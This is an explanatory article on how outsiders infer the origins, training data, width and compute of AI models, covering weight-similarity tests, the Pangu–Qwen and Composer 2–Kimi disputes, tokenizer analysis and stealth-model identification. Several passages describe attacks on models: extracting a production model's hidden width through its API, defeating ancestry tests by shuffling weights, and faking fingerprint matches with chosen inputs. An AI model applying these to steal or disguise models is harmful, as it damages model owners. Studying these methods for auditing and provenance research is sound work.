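Most developers on Hugging Face start from someone else's weights and train them further, which is much cheaper than starting from random numbers. They can name the parent model in an optional metadata field called base_model, but the site doesn't verify what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that over 60% of models there have no documented parent.

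Developers type this information by hand, so a completed field can still be misleading. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) tried to build a family tree from the metadata of 760,460 models. They found ambiguous references to parent models, and models that didn't follow the naming rules in their parents' licences. A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can also leave the field empty.

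The next thing to compare is structure, meaning the names and shapes of the tensors. If these match in two models, one of the developers probably used the other's code, or both used the same third party's. A match is weak evidence that the models share weights. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. Bin Adil and Aamir included it in their database as a lookalike that a good test should reject.

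The best-known dispute about tensor names and shapes concerned Yi-34B, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI released in November 2023. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, pointed out on Yi's Hugging Face page that it seemed to have Llama's architecture with two tensors renamed. Anyone could check this in the files. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and agreed to change the names back, but maintained that it had trained the weights from scratch.

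The admission settled the question of architecture, but not whether 01.AI had also used Llama's weights, which matching shapes can't establish. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied several measures of similarity to open models, including Yi-6B, a smaller sibling of the 34-billion-parameter model. Yi-6B and Llama-2-7B scored 0.007 and 0.066 on two direct comparisons of weights, while 20 pairs in which one model was a known descendant of the other all scored at least 0.996 on both. This is good evidence that 01.AI did not build Yi-6B from Llama 2's weights, and indirect evidence that the same is true of the larger model.

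### A statistical test for shared origin

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers remain afterwards. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that trained models could still be matched with their own starting weights at every checkpoint, with p-values below 0.01. Two models trained from the same starting weights therefore resemble each other in ways that models with different starting weights don't.

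*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a formal test. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent (*H*₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂). It holds if the developers started each model from separate random numbers. Such models count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs (distillation).

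The test relies on the units inside a layer having no natural order. Shuffling them and rearranging the connected weights to match leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. With the usual ways of initialising and training a model, every order is equally likely. So if two models are independent, a shuffled copy of the first should resemble the second about as much as the original does. But if one model descends from the other, each unit still corresponds to the unit in the same position in the other model, and shuffling destroys the resemblance.

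In the basic version, one makes *T* shuffled copies of the first model and measures how similar each is to the second. If *r* copies are at least as similar to the second model as the original is, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*T* + 1). With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. Lowering that minimum requires more copies, which take more computing.

Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It pairs the units in one model's layer with those in the other's to maximize total similarity, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both layers. For a layer with *h* units, it calculates Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. The correlation is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position and close to 0 if the pairing is random. The test calculates a p-value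 for each layer and combines them using Fisher's method, a standard formula.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. According to public documentation, 69 of the pairs were related. The faster test gave every related pair a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number a computer can normally represent. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained a descendant of Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama's answers differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did, even though Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2 and trained the original Llama separately.

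The researchers also checked for false alarms in a hard case by training two 7-billion-parameter models with the same design and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. The lowest p-value across four checkpoints and four versions of the test was 0.027, which is unremarkable among sixteen results.

They also applied the test to a real case where the ancestry was known. Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged that the company had trained it from Llama 2. The test gave an extremely small p-value for Miqu and Llama 2, compared with 0.571 for Llama 2 and the separately trained Llama 3.1.

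Someone who copies a model can defeat the standard test by shuffling the model's units, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues propose a second test that withstands this. In gated designs like SwiGLU, two matrices must keep their units in the same order, or the model stops working. The second test pairs up units separately for each matrix and checks whether the two pairings agree, so shuffling both matrices together doesn't affect the result. It still detected the connection after the researchers replaced any one of the 32 layers and retrained that layer from scratch. It also works between different architectures, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models. But it lacks the standard test's mathematical guarantee, and the evidence that its results behave like p-values comes from 141 unrelated pairs of models.

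### Error rates of newer methods

Since then, many research groups have published fingerprints, which are compact summaries of a model that should stay similar in its descendants. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025; version dated February 2026) compares its own method, MDIR, with four others on a shared benchmark. The table shows the share of related pairs each method found when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of unrelated pairs.

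| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the model's gradients respond to changed inputs | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weight matrices | 94.3% |
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Embeddings, then other matrices | 100% |

MDIR looks for the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. This rotation leaves most dimensions nearly unchanged if the models are related and is effectively random if they aren't. A number called the trace, *c*, is close to 0 for a random rotation and equals the model's width, *n*, for one that changes nothing. The method searches over every possible reordering of the dimensions, so Zhang and Goldstein multiply the probability of a chance match by the number of orderings and get roughly *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2).

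They tested this on a model with a new tokenizer, which is one way to disguise a copy. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba with a width of 896, deleted its embeddings and trained new ones for a different vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens the trace was 94.5, too low to count as evidence, since it has to exceed about 102 before the formula gives a probability below one. After 3.28 billion tokens it was 179.6, and the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. A different tokenizer is therefore no proof of independent origin. (Nobody should take such a p-value literally, because an error in the labels or the code is far more likely.)

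A perfect benchmark score also depends on which pairs of models were tested. Zhang and Goldstein note that their benchmark lacked models that developers had made by removing or duplicating layers. Bin Adil and Aamir's program gave the right parent for all 13 models in its main test, but it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had stacked two overlapping parts of the 32-layer Mistral-7B to make a 48-layer model. MDIR identified both parts. Bin Adil and Aamir's program also raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%.

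Even a low false-match rate becomes a problem when one compares a model with thousands of others. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, so a test that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 10,000 would produce about 290 false parents in a search of the whole site. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists such collisions in large registries among the problems that need more study.

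An accuser can also fake a match if the fingerprint depends on which text the tester feeds the models. *SELF* (2025) raised the HuRef similarity of Llama2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% by searching for suitable inputs, without changing either model. A match from such a method is therefore weak evidence of copying unless other people can choose the inputs.

Besides parentage, weights can reveal how a model was merged and how much later training changed it. Many hobbyists merge models by averaging their weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of one three-way merge to within 0.011 of the published recipe. Chen and colleagues measured how far later training had turned the main directions in a model's weight matrices, on a scale where 1 means no change. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 after they trained it on 10% of a small instruction dataset and 0.889 after they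 trained it on the full dataset. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions scored 0.823 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.208 for Qwen3-4B. This suggests that Alibaba changed the newer generation much more after pretraining, although the two models also differ in size and design.

Other methods require running the model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and Zhang (2026) follow how a model transforms its input from layer to layer, and report that this separates related from unrelated models even after fine-tuning, pruning and merging. Tests that compare weights cannot detect distillation, because the student model shares no weights with its teacher, so evidence of distillation has to come from the text the models generate.

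### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model trained on its own Ascend chips. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei on GitHub of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper behind the accusation, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), introduced the method labelled PDF in the table above.

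Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices in every layer. This gave them four curves running from the first layer to the last, and they correlated each curve with the same curve from another model. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. They wrote that most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu's feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, showed a similar pattern.

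Developers can turn an ordinary model such as Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward layers to make the experts, a technique called upcycling. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B to make Pangu, then trained it on trillions of tokens. As a precedent, they pointed to Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, whose attention curves still resembled those of the model that Alibaba had upcycled. Pangu's different tokenizer was harder to explain, and they guessed that Huawei had given new random embeddings to tokens that Qwen lacked.

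The GitHub post also cited a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, reported that a former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the company's Noah's Ark Lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. That would explain the copyright notice, since open-source licences usually require anyone reusing code to keep such notices. The notice is good evidence that Huawei used Alibaba's code, but little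 evidence of where the model's weights came from. The Decoder reported that the original analysis had disappeared from GitHub and was available only in a web archive.

The score of 0.927 looked decisive mainly because of the comparison range Yoon and colleagues gave. Chen and colleagues later calculated the same statistic for 27 pairs of models from different developers with no shared base model. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five of those scored above 0.927, with a high of 0.956 for Llama-2-7B and an early DeepSeek model. A direct comparison of the weights gave less than 0.01 for all 27 pairs, so hidden copying is an unlikely explanation. Treating 0.927 as proof of descent would mean wrongly accusing the developers in five of the 27 cases.

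This result is compatible with the 99.2% that PDF achieved on Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' data, the 20 known descendants all scored at least 0.997. The method works well with a threshold near that level, and Pangu's score of 0.927 is well below it. One can still argue that trillions of tokens of further training would lower a true descendant's score that far. The 27 pairs are also all smaller models, and Yoon and colleagues expect their method to work better on large ones. The correlation was a reasonable ground for investigating Pangu, but not for the paper's charge of "potential fabrication in technical reporting".

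Neither side has admitted anything that would settle the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein still put Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin" in 2026. Pangu's weights are public, so others can run stronger tests on them. Huawei could also help its case by publishing early checkpoints, since a model that started from random weights should look random early in training.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

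In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. The announcement did not name a base model. Soon afterwards a user found an identifier in the editor's traffic that referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

Composer 2 is a closed model, so nobody outside Cursor could compare its weights with Kimi's, and none of the tests above applied. The evidence was a string, like the GPT-5.6 entries in Codex. It was not proof, but it was stronger evidence than most such strings because Cursor had no obvious reason to name its own model after a competitor's.

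Cursor confirmed the connection within days. Its staff said that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5, that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and that the company should have credited Kimi in the announcement. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model with authorisation, through a commercial partner. These statements are stronger evidence of Composer's ancestry than any correlation is of Pangu's. The figure of a quarter still rests on Cursor's word. An outsider would need training records to check it, and Composer's weights to measure how much Cursor had changed the base model.

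## What tokenizers, outputs and interfaces show about closed models

Users of a closed model, such as Composer 2, can't see its weights, but they can see its answers and the number of tokens they are billed for. Companies have often published the tokenizer so that customers can estimate a bill in advance, and until 2024 some also let customers see much of the scoring behind each answer. Researchers have used this material to try to work out what text a lab collected, how wide its model is, how recent the model's knowledge is, whether a given document was in the training data, and who made an unattributed model.

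### Merge rules and the mix of training text

Nearly all labs build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes, which in English are single characters, and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a large sample of text. It joins the most common pair into a new token, records this as a merge rule, and repeats the process until the vocabulary is as large as the lab wants. The tokenizer needs the ordered list of rules to split new text, so anyone who has the tokenizer also has the list.

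The order of a tokenizer's rules depends on what was common in the lab's sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd rule joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in code and rare in prose. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this kind of evidence to calculate the mix of data in a tokenizer's training sample.

Suppose an outsider wants to know what share of a tokenizer's text, *a*, was code, and that the rest was English. The outsider takes samples of both and counts three pairs. (The numbers here are invented.)

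| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code | In the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 2 | 42 | 2 + 40*a* |
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 | 30 − 20*a* |
| "i" and "n" | 15 | 20 | 15 + 5*a* |

If the first rule joins two spaces, that pair must have been at least as common as "th". So 2 + 40*a* ≥ 30 − 20*a*, and code made up at least 47% of the text. If the second rule joins "t" and "h", then 30 − 20*a* ≥ 15 + 5*a*, and code made up at most 60%. These two rules alone put the share of code between 47% and 60%, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of rules.

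Let αᵢ be the share of category *i* and *c*ᵢ(*p*) the count of pair *p* in a sample of that category, after applying all the earlier rules. If the next rule joins pair *m*, then Σαᵢ*c*ᵢ(*m*) ≥ Σαᵢ*c*ᵢ(*p*) for every other pair *p*. Since the outsider's samples are not the lab's own text, some of these inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and use a linear program to find the shares that minimize the total violation.

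They tested this on tokenizers they had trained themselves on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points (converted from the mean squared errors they report). It rose to about 1.4 points for five kinds of mostly English material, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. It was about 1.7 points when they trained the tokenizers on web text in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia. An outsider studying a commercial tokenizer is closer to this last situation, because they can't sample from the lab's own collection.

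The method estimated 99.1% English for GPT-2, whose training text OpenAI had described as English. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, it estimated 62.6% code and only 3.2% non-English text. The estimate for GPT-4o's tokenizer was 39.0% non-English text, with 68 languages that each made up at least 0.1% of the data. The estimates for the tokenizer that Anthropic apparently used for Claude 1 and 2 were 57.5% code and 3.7% non-English text. Anthropic didn't publish Claude 3's tokenizer, so nobody could repeat the analysis on it.

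All these figures describe the text a lab used to train its tokenizer, which can differ greatly from the text it used to train the model. Meta's first Llama is the clearest case because Meta published its data sources. About 82% of the model's training text came from two web collections and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues inferred that the tokenizer's training text was 11.3% web text and 23.1% books, a difference much larger than the errors in their tests. They suggest that Meta built the tokenizer mainly on books because books use a more standard vocabulary.

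Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by copying the 100,000 merge rules of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and adding 27,744 of its own, so anyone who analysed the first part of the list would be studying OpenAI's text. The added rules point to 48.5% non-English text, whereas Meta reported only that more than 5% of the model's training data was non-English. The higher figure is good evidence that Meta wanted the tokenizer to handle more languages, but it is a poor estimate of the mix in the model's training data. The same caution applies to the estimate of 62.6% code from GPT-3.5's tokenizer. OpenAI reused that tokenizer for GPT-4, so the calculation would give the same result for GPT-4 whatever its training data.

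### Rare tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary

Since 2024, researchers have looked more closely at individual tokens. Some of their methods can also test whether the model was trained on the text a token came from.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the long Chinese tokens (more than two characters) in the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A panel of six experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as pollution, mostly phrases from gambling and pornographic sites. The share was 1.0% for Alibaba's Qwen and 0.17% for DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4's vocabulary had no such tokens. A phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text used to build the tokenizer, so OpenAI had evidently done little to clean the Chinese web text it used for the new one.

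Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much such text there was. Tokens are numbered in the order they are created, so a token's number roughly indicates its frequency rank. In natural language, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank (Zipf's law). They fitted this relation on open datasets and estimated that pages connected with one adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They had no ground truth for this figure and could only check that adding such pages to an open dataset produced similar tokens.

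The estimate also assumes that OpenAI used the same text for the tokenizer and the model, which the researchers' own tests give some reason to doubt. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of ordinary Chinese tokens and could repeat 96.0% of them, but it correctly explained only 43.7% of the polluted tokens and could repeat only 54.2%. Zhang and colleagues think that the phrases were common in pretraining and absent from later stages. It is at least as plausible that OpenAI cleaned the model's data more thoroughly than the tokenizer's, so that these tokens were rare throughout the model's training.

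The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 gave outsiders a better way to investigate. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the models' tokenizer extends GPT-4o's with a few tokens for the chat format. The public weights therefore include an embedding (a row of 2,880 numbers) for practically every token that OpenAI's closed models use. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis posted later that year, measured the length of each row. Training changes a token's row when the token appears in the text, while weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks all rows slightly at every step, so tokens that never appeared should have short rows. Some of the longest rows for non-English tokens belonged to Chinese gambling and adult phrases and to words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus.

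One reader objected that several things affect the length of a row and that the argument from shrinking assumes details of the training set-up. The objection is fair, and the lengths are best used to choose which tokens to test. The analysis then tested the suspicious Chinese tokens by asking GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models to translate each one four times. A model receives a token as a number, without the characters inside it, so it can translate the token reliably only if that token appeared in its training. Of the 49 tokens listed, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, got them all right, so the phrases are not hard to translate.

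The 18 successes are good evidence that those phrases were in GPT-5's training text, although they don't show where OpenAI got them. The models did better on phrases with more search results on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), where many of them appear in spam repositories and lists of banned words. But a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too. The 19 strings the models failed on were frequent enough in the tokenizer's training text to become tokens, but they seem to have been rare or absent in GPT-5's.

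### Output scores and hidden width

A language model's last step multiplies its hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers, by a fixed table *W* with *d* columns and one row for each of the *v* tokens in its vocabulary. The result, *ℓ* = *Wh*, is a list of scores, one per token. The number *d* is the model's width. For gpt-oss-120b, *d* is 2,880 and *v* is 201,088.

Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same *d* columns. In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, each list would have five scores, but any third list would be a combination of the first two, as long as those two were not multiples of each other. Likewise, a real model of width *d* can't produce more than *d* independent lists of scores, however many prompts it receives. Converting scores to probabilities removes only a constant that all the scores share, so someone who can observe enough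 of the probabilities can in principle find *d* without seeing any weights.

Two groups reported in March 2024 that this worked on commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. The researchers also measured two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo but withheld the results at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Few inferences about closed models have been confirmed so clearly, and this was possible because the researchers had asked OpenAI for permission beforehand.

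In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width. Their raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650. They argued that the true value was probably 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the measurement and widths are usually powers of two. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo had a similar number of active parameters.

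Both steps are less certain than the measurement. OpenAI has often used widths that are not powers of two, including the 1,536 that Carlini and colleagues found that same month and the 2,880 of gpt-oss. Width also predicts total size poorly, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge for mixtures of experts. The two gpt-oss models have the same width, but one has about 117 billion parameters and the other about 20 billion.

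The space of possible outputs can also identify a model. In tests on small open models, Finlayson and colleagues could match an output to the exact training checkpoint that produced it. An outsider could use this to classify unannounced updates. If a model's scores changed but stayed within the same space, the company had probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new space would suggest fuller retraining.

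After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in ways that made such measurements much harder or more expensive. The published widths are therefore mostly of historical interest. The mathematics still holds for any model with an ordinary final layer, but outsiders now see much less of that layer's output.

### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Labs usually state one knowledge cutoff for a model, such as June 2024 for gpt-oss. But a model learns from many sources, and its knowledge of each may end at a different time. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date that best fits the model's knowledge of that source, and proposes a way to measure it.

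Researchers can find a model's effective cutoff by measuring how well it predicts different dated versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia articles. They use perplexity, exp(−(1/*n*)Σ log *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of the text's *n* tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. They then combine the results for many articles by date, and the effective cutoff is the date with the lowest perplexity.

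The date of the text a model had learned best often differed from the cutoff date its developer had stated. Cheng and colleagues examined open training datasets and traced the difference to two causes. A web crawl collected in one year contains a lot of older material, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made and never updated. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs often miss copies that differ by a few edits, so several old versions of an article can remain beside a single new one. The model then learns the old version best, even though the new one was in its data.

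A stated cutoff is closer to the date of the newest training material than to that of typical material. An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one may be a clue to how the lab filtered its data, but it doesn't show that the lab misreported the cutoff. Two models with the same pattern of effective cutoffs across several sources may share much of their pretraining data, or only a public web crawl.

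Most of this is hard to apply to closed models because it requires the probabilities a model assigns to text the tester supplies. In 2023, OpenAI removed the most direct way to get these. Outsiders can still ask a closed model about dated events, but this is a cruder test. A model may fail to answer questions about an event covered in its training data, and a product with web search can answer correctly about events after its training.

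### Tests for training-data membership

A membership test is meant to determine whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Most methods score each document, for example by how well the model predicts it, and treat a high score as a sign of membership. Researchers rate a method by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

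For closed models, it is hard to find documents known to be in or out of the training data. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. BookMIA does the same with famous older books and books published after 2023. But the two groups also differ in subject and vocabulary, so a method can separate them just by telling old text from new. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple classifiers that looked only at the documents, never at a model, did better on several published test sets than the best membership tests had. High scores on those sets are therefore not evidence that a method detects training data. Other work from 2024 found that many methods did little better than chance when members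 and non-members came from the same kind of text.

Later studies have been more careful, and their results mostly modest. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained their own models of up to a billion parameters, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. Even a strong and very compute-intensive attack stayed below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings.

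*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a document was in a model's training data. The test needs only the model's text output, so it can be used on closed models. The researchers give the model the opening of a document, ask for many continuations, and measure how much of the real continuation appears in them as matching runs of words. On the WikiMIA benchmark, the test had an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier method that also used only text output.

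An AUC of 0.64 is not much use for deciding whether a single document was in the training data. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members would catch only about 13% of members. Hallinan and colleagues also acknowledge the problem with WikiMIA's dates, so the 0.64 may not entirely reflect membership. A model can also complete a passage about a well-known old subject because it read about the subject elsewhere. To reduce this problem, Hallinan and colleagues built a harder set that pairs an old version of a Wikipedia summary, the member, with a new version of the same summary, the non-member.

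They also found that newer models such as GPT-4o resist their test better than GPT-3.5 does, and interpreted this as a trend towards better privacy protection. That may be right, but outsiders can't distinguish deliberate protection from other changes that reduce memorisation, such as more thorough removal of duplicate training data.

Positive results are much more convincing when the model reproduces something it could hardly have guessed. A long word-for-word continuation of an obscure text is strong evidence that the training data included a copy, and GPT-5's translations of rare tokens are useful for a similar reason. But a model memorises only a small part of its training data, so failure to reproduce a text doesn't show that the text was absent.

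### Stealth models and the case of Ox Alpha

Labs sometimes test an unreleased model by offering it to the public under an invented name. Many of these "stealth" models appear on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. Outsiders try to identify the maker, which often comes forward within weeks, so stealth models are a good test of inference from outputs alone.

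Asking a model who made it is usually an unreliable way to find out. A consultancy's blog post about the anonymous model Ox Alpha reproduces standing instructions that required the model to call itself ox-alpha, from an undisclosed organisation, and never identify itself as anything else. Even without such instructions, a model may name the wrong company because it was trained on text written by another company's model.

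The token count on a bill is harder to disguise. Different tokenizers split the same unusual string into different numbers of tokens, so a tester can send a set of strings, record the counts and compare them with those of known tokenizers. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) set out this method in February for an earlier stealth model, which turned out to be GLM-5 from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Labs tend to keep a tokenizer for a long time, so the counts can point to a maker, but davedean warned that they couldn't distinguish GLM-5 from GLM-4.8, both hypothetical at the time.

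Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. It was free and accepted about a million tokens of text, images and video. Three days later, SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) described the attempts to identify it. A developer known as unclecode had built a tool that sends nine probes to an anonymous model and compares its responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four that counted tokens. No other lab's best candidate matched more than two of those four. The circumstantial evidence also pointed to Z.ai, which had used OpenRouter for Pony Alpha and had released GLM-5.3 six days before Ox Alpha appeared.

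Some testers instead suspected the MiMo team at Xiaomi, which had also previewed models anonymously, and one reading of the token counts pointed to an OpenAI tokenizer. But *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a newsletter item, listed further evidence for Z.ai, including matching ways of encoding video and near-identical responses.

The token counts had led to the right company within three days. Z.ai released the model as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources 'Ox Alpha' model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). OpenRouter's page for the model, *Ox Alpha* (2026), now names Z.ai as the developer, and a company filing on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, refers to "GLM-5.3-Flash (Ox-Alpha)".

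The tokenizer match revealed much less about the model. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* compares it with GLM-5.2, which had 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and describes a new mixture of attention layers and the mHC connections that DeepSeek used in V4. None of these details could be inferred from a tokenizer match. Unclecode had warned that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", and the caution was justified, since the closest match was a sibling of the model.

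Early guesses about Ox Alpha's quality were less accurate. One developer, Ben Davis, ran it on ten tasks from a software engineering benchmark, where it scored above 80%, against 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Davis warned that the sample was small, and with ten tasks the margin of error on such a score is roughly 25 percentage points either way. On the full benchmark, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting.

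Ox Alpha was also a fairly easy case, because its maker had already published models with the same tokenizer. OpenRouter lists two other stealth models whose makers have come forward. Space Bunny Alpha was from MiniMax, an established Chinese lab, and Union Alpha was from a newcomer called Unbiased. A newcomer may have no earlier model to compare with, and if it borrows another company's tokenizer, the token counts point to that company instead. If Cursor had previewed Composer 2 anonymously and kept Kimi K2.5's tokenizer, testers would probably have credited the model to Moonshot.

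Newer methods compare the answers themselves. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by how often they give each possible one-token answer, which requires neither scores nor long texts. The method is mainly meant for checking resellers, because recent audits found that a substantial share of commercial services were not running the weights their vendors had specified. This is a problem for every method that relies on a closed model's outputs, since a tester who uses a reseller may be measuring a different model. For stealth models, this kind of fingerprint has the same limitation as a token count. It can show that an anonymous model is one that testers already know, but it cannot identify a model that nobody has seen before.

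## Estimating the training compute of models whose makers do not state it

Most labs don't publish how much compute they use to train their models. Forecasters want this figure because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. An outsider can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. For closed models, estimating compute mostly means guessing whichever of these inputs are missing.

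Training compute normally covers the runs that produced the final weights. It includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results, but excludes failed experiments and running the model for customers. The boundary is less clear when a lab builds one model from another. Cursor attributed about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so an estimate for Composer 2 depends on whether it includes that quarter. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

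### Two ways to calculate it

When a model processes a token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In training, it must then work out how to change the weights, and does so by passing the error in the model's prediction backwards through the layers. For each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's input (two more operations per parameter) and on the layer's weights (another two). Training therefore takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. With *N* active parameters and *D* tokens, training compute is

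*C* ≈ 6*ND*

The formula leaves out some smaller computations, mainly the comparisons between tokens in attention, which grow with the length of the text. It also fits reinforcement learning badly, because in that stage the model generates a lot of text, at two operations per parameter per token, and the lab may train it on only part of that text.

The other calculation requires no information about the model itself:

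*C* = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, which is the number of operations per second it can perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the lab achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so utilisation of 30–40% is common for a large run.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the two-byte BF16 format and about twice as many in the one-byte FP8 format. An operation counts the same in either format, so a lab that switches to FP8 can nearly double its training compute without buying more chips.

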